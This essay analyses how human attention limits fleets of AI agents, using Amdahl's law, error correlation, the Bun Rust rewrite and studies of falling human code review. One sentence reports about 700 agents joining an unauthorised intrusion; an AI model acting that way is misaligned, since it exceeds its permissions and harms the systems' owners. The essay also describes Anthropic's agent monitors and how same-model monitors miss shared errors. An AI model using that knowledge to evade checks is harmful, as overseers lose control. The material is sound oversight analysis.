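*Serial speed* is how many steps a system completes in an hour when each step depends on the one before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible. It finished in about two hours what Anthropic considers two to three days of work, roughly ten times as fast as an engineer working eight-hour days.

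*Parallel work* means running many instances at once. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The bots that bet on hundreds of prediction markets a week have the same advantage on a smaller scale.

A large amount of parallel work can look like greater skill. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents reached 97%, while two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents may have had better ideas, but they also worked a combined 800 hours, while the two researchers put in perhaps 80. People had chosen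 the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

*Copyability* means that once one instance has a skill, every instance can have it. A company can run ten more copies of a model just by paying for the computing power, while a hospital that wants ten more surgeons has to wait years for them to train. Anthropic reports that its individual developers used Claude to move ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, to new programming languages in a single month. Such projects used to take years.

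Copying spreads only what a model has already learned. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace. Privacy rules and trade secrets can stop the system from using what it learned in one workplace at another. Self-driving cars improved through a loop of driving, collecting data and retraining, much as AlphaZero did by playing itself, but the process took over two decades because mistakes on a road are dangerous.

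### Narrow tools and general agents

Narayanan and Kapoor think few jobs need superhuman speed, and they recommend narrow automatic tools for those that do. The stock market is a good example. Automated trading probably contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, and new curbs followed, including circuit breakers that automatically halt trading under rules people set in advance, faster than anybody could.

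But speed can help in a job that doesn't require it, as it helped AI against the elite debaters. It can also determine whether people attempt a job. A company might never start a rewrite of its main program that would hold up every other improvement for a year, but it might well start one that takes two weeks.

A narrow tool also works only if people can say beforehand exactly what it should do. That is possible for a circuit breaker but not for an agent that has to find out why tens of thousands of jobs are crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor can respond with the argument from tools. One person can direct many general agents and so use their speed, numbers and copied skills, although she can't copy her own attention.

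### Where attention runs out

Suppose each job takes an agent 57 minutes, plus 3 minutes of a person's time for instructions and checking. She can keep 20 agents busy, and they finish 20 jobs an hour. If the agents become three times as fast, each finishes a job in 19 minutes, and she can keep only about seven busy. They still finish 20 jobs an hour, because giving instructions and checking 20 jobs takes her the full hour.

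*Amdahl's law*, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, describes the same limit for a single large job. If a share *s* of the work needs a person and *N* agents divide the rest equally between them, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If 10% of the work needs a person, 1,000 agents give a speed-up of 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or 9.9. Anthropic's 30,000 would give slightly less than 10, which is the limit for any number of agents. Halving the person's share to 5% would raise the limit to 20, so beyond about a hundred agents, simplifying the checking helps much more than adding agents.

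A company can hire more people to check. This helps if the checks are separate, like reading a thousand unrelated contracts, but less if someone has to understand how all the pieces fit together.

Anthropic's monitoring recorded more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. If people spent ten seconds on each, they would need about 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work by more than 17,000 people. An automatic monitor therefore screens every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A separate system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a human, Mint reports. Engineers also look at what their own agents produce, so people see more than these 50 cases, but they can't watch most of what the agents do.

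### Copies make the same mistakes

A thousand copies can check each other's work, which would seem to save human attention. How much it saves depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 agents each estimate how long a project will take, and somebody averages the answers. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, *N* estimates are worth as much as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

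independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 estimates are worth about two.

Dividing the top and bottom by *N* turns this into Amdahl's formula, with the correlation in place of the share of work that needs a person. The same table therefore gives both the speed-up and the number of independent opinions:

| Share that needs a person, or correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Any number |
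|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (0.01) | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | below 100 |
| 10% (0.1) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | below 10 |
| 50% (0.5) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | below 2 |

People's errors are correlated too. All 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge failed on the same families. But two people have at least had different teachers and jobs, while two copies of a model learned from exactly the same data.

A weaker reviewer can be worth adding if its errors are independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose an agent checks code containing 1,000 bugs and misses 100. A second reviewer that is equally good and errs independently would miss only 10 of those 100. A copy of the agent whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's would miss 55. A person who misses 30% of all bugs, independently of the agent, would miss 30. She would therefore add more than the copy, despite being a much worse reviewer. A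 different AI model might do the same, so the example supports using varied reviewers, not necessarily human ones.

Shared errors matter less where a reliable test can identify a right answer, as the proof checker Lean does in mathematics, because one success in a hundred attempts is then enough. They matter most when someone exploits them, because a flaw like the Go program KataGo's failure to recognise rings of stones exists in every copy. Agents can also misbehave together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents joined an unauthorised intrusion in July 2026.

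### A million lines in eleven days

Software is the best place to see what one person with many agents can do. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who now works for Anthropic, decided to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner set up four separate working copies of the project, each with 16 Claude agents writing and saving code at the same time. Every change had to pass two reviews designed to find fault with it. The agents rewrote all 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust in about two days, but none of the result compiled, meaning the computer could not yet turn it into a working program. Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.

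The whole job took 11 days and produced over a million lines of Rust. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, it would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. If he is right, the job went about 33 times as fast, and by Amdahl's law at most 3% of the original work can still have needed him. His estimate is untested because nobody did the job by hand, and his employer sells the agents, so it benefits if they look fast.

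He did not read the million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading alone would have taken him 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. For most of the 11 days he watched the process, read its output for signs of trouble, and had Claude change the procedure when something kept going wrong (quoted in Willison, 2026). His confidence in the code came largely from Bun's test suite, a set of automatic checks with a million assertions about what the program should do. The tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they also worked on the new version.

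This is the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Sumner chose the goal, supervised the process and decided whether to use the result, while the agents did the fast part. But a port is unusually easy to supervise, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and in this case the tests already existed. Someone designing a new program has to decide what it should do, and she can't use a test suite to check whether she decided well.

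Releasing the Rust version of Bun took longer than writing it. Willison found on 19 July that it was already running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but that Bun had released it only in a test version, not in a regular release. Its version number dated from 17 May.

### More code, fewer readers

Few projects have a million checks, so most software companies ask a colleague to read each change. A programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and a reviewer comments on it, approves it or sends it back. An approved change can be merged into the main program.

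In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The researchers cautiously attribute an increase of about 46% to AI, since other things changed at the company too.

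By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

By these figures, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number on which a person commented rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more careful reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

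This does not seem to have harmed the company yet. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly, and so did the other signs of trouble that He and colleagues could measure. Much of the human review may have added little, or the damage may take longer to appear, for example as code that nobody at the company understands. The researchers warn that their measures miss service breakdowns and hard-to-maintain code. They also chose a company unusually well suited to AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on it.

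Human review still slowed the work where it took place. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for their size, author and month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite in a comparison of five coding agents, whose pull requests merged faster on average than those by people. One possible reason is that developers give some agents simpler tasks. Another is that the agents' pull requests get little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that a person and an AI had written together received no review or comment from anyone else.

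Running many agents at once seems to go with even less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests written without AI, but fewer than 30% of those from developers who operate fleets of agents. Agents don't account for the whole gap, because the same developers' work had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use. People who dislike waiting for reviews may also be more likely to use fleets. Human comments per thousand lines have fallen for every kind of pull request, including those written without AI.

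Automatic reviewers could in principle take over the load, but their effect on speed is small. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), pull requests written by people merged at a rate only about 4% higher when GitHub's Copilot had reviewed them. For pull requests written by bots, the rate was about 21% lower. Automatic review could still improve quality. Anthropic's engineers had missed all the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website, and the company estimates that an automatic Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them.

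### Writing software and releasing it

If people's attention limits what agents can achieve, the gains should shrink as work moves from writing code to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

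| What developers produced | Amount after adopting all three generations of AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers thus wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At 0, neither can replace the other at all, and at any value below 1, a shortage of one wastes much of the other.

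A simple version with a single stage shows how strong the effect is. Let code and human review matter equally at the start, and set both to 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3).

If review stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Under Amdahl's law, output could double in a similar case, because the law assumes that people can use the time they save on writing to review.

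The count of releases may understate the benefit. A developer who publishes a new version every month may put more into each one, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use. But usage figures also suggest a limited benefit. New apps became more common on most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. Either the extra apps are not very good, or customers have no more time for new apps than before. If customers' time is the limit, an AI system working without any programmers would face it too.

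Anthropic's gains also look smaller when measured by results than by code. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and says that human review has become a new bottleneck. METR, which had access to internal data, concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

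Doubling the pace of progress is still a large gain for a whole company. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report. Experts had disagreed widely about how much faster staff would have to work to produce a doubling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about five times, and interprets Anthropic's own estimate as implying about forty. METR's result fits the lower figure better, because nobody claims that Anthropic's staff are working forty times as fast. Some of the acceleration may come from other sources, such as more computing power.

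### Keeping people in charge

A person who reviews everything the AI agents produce stays in charge, but the team can then work only as fast as she reads. If she skips the review for part of the job, that part moves at the agents' pace, but AI is then doing it alone rather than as part of a team, though she still answers for the result.

*The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by a software engineer, sets out the two options. A project can limit what comes in, as the open-source project Pi does by automatically closing pull requests from people it doesn't already trust, or it can let the machine review its own code. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem and expect that a rule requiring human approval of every AI action will usually either turn the human into a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe competitor. The company with the doubled output shows how this can begin. A person approved about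 half of its pull requests without commenting, at a time when each reviewer had twice as many to get through.

Whether review is worth the delay depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose agents working alone complete 100 changes a day, of which 95 are sound. With a person reviewing everything, the team completes 20 a day, of which 99% are sound. The person adds 4 percentage points of accuracy, more than in most of the medical trials. But the agents alone deliver 95 sound changes and 5 bad ones a day, while the team delivers 19.8 sound and 0.2 bad. If a sound change is worth £1,000, the team comes out ahead only if a bad one costs more than about £15,700. That is easily true for a bank's payment system, but not for a page of holiday photographs.

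Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods between the two extremes, such as audits and monitoring. A company could have a person check a random 5% of changes. If 20 of 1,000 changes are bad, she will find one on average, with about a 64% chance of finding at least one. Over several weeks, these checks would show her whether quality was slipping. But on average 19 of the 20 bad changes would still get through, so random checks suit mistakes that people can fix later.

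She would find more if an automatic monitor sent her the most suspicious changes, as Anthropic's does with 50 cases a week. But she would never see what the monitor overlooked. If the monitor is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may overlook the very mistakes that model tends to make. It would therefore be sensible to use a different model as the monitor and keep some random checks. Even then, she would have to judge correctly when to override the agents, which doctors often failed to do.

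Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly supervised AI would make too many errors to be good business. The evidence from software is not encouraging so far. At one company under pressure to produce more, human review became rarer but the visible signs of quality did not get worse, so managers had little reason to restore it. If problems take years to appear, companies will respond only after a lot of this code has accumulated.

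Other fields may not follow software development, which accounts for nearly half of all the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Programmers can also catch errors quickly with compilers and tests, but lawyers and headteachers have no equivalent. People in such fields will have to do a larger share of the checking, so by Amdahl's law they can gain less from a thousand agents.

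In some work, waiting for results takes longer than anything the person or the AI does. Anthropic notes that more intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use. If a clinical trial takes three years, a doctor who spends a week reviewing the plan adds less than 1% to the total time, and an AI system working alone would also have to wait for the patients' results. The choice between speed and control is hardest when human review is the only slow step.
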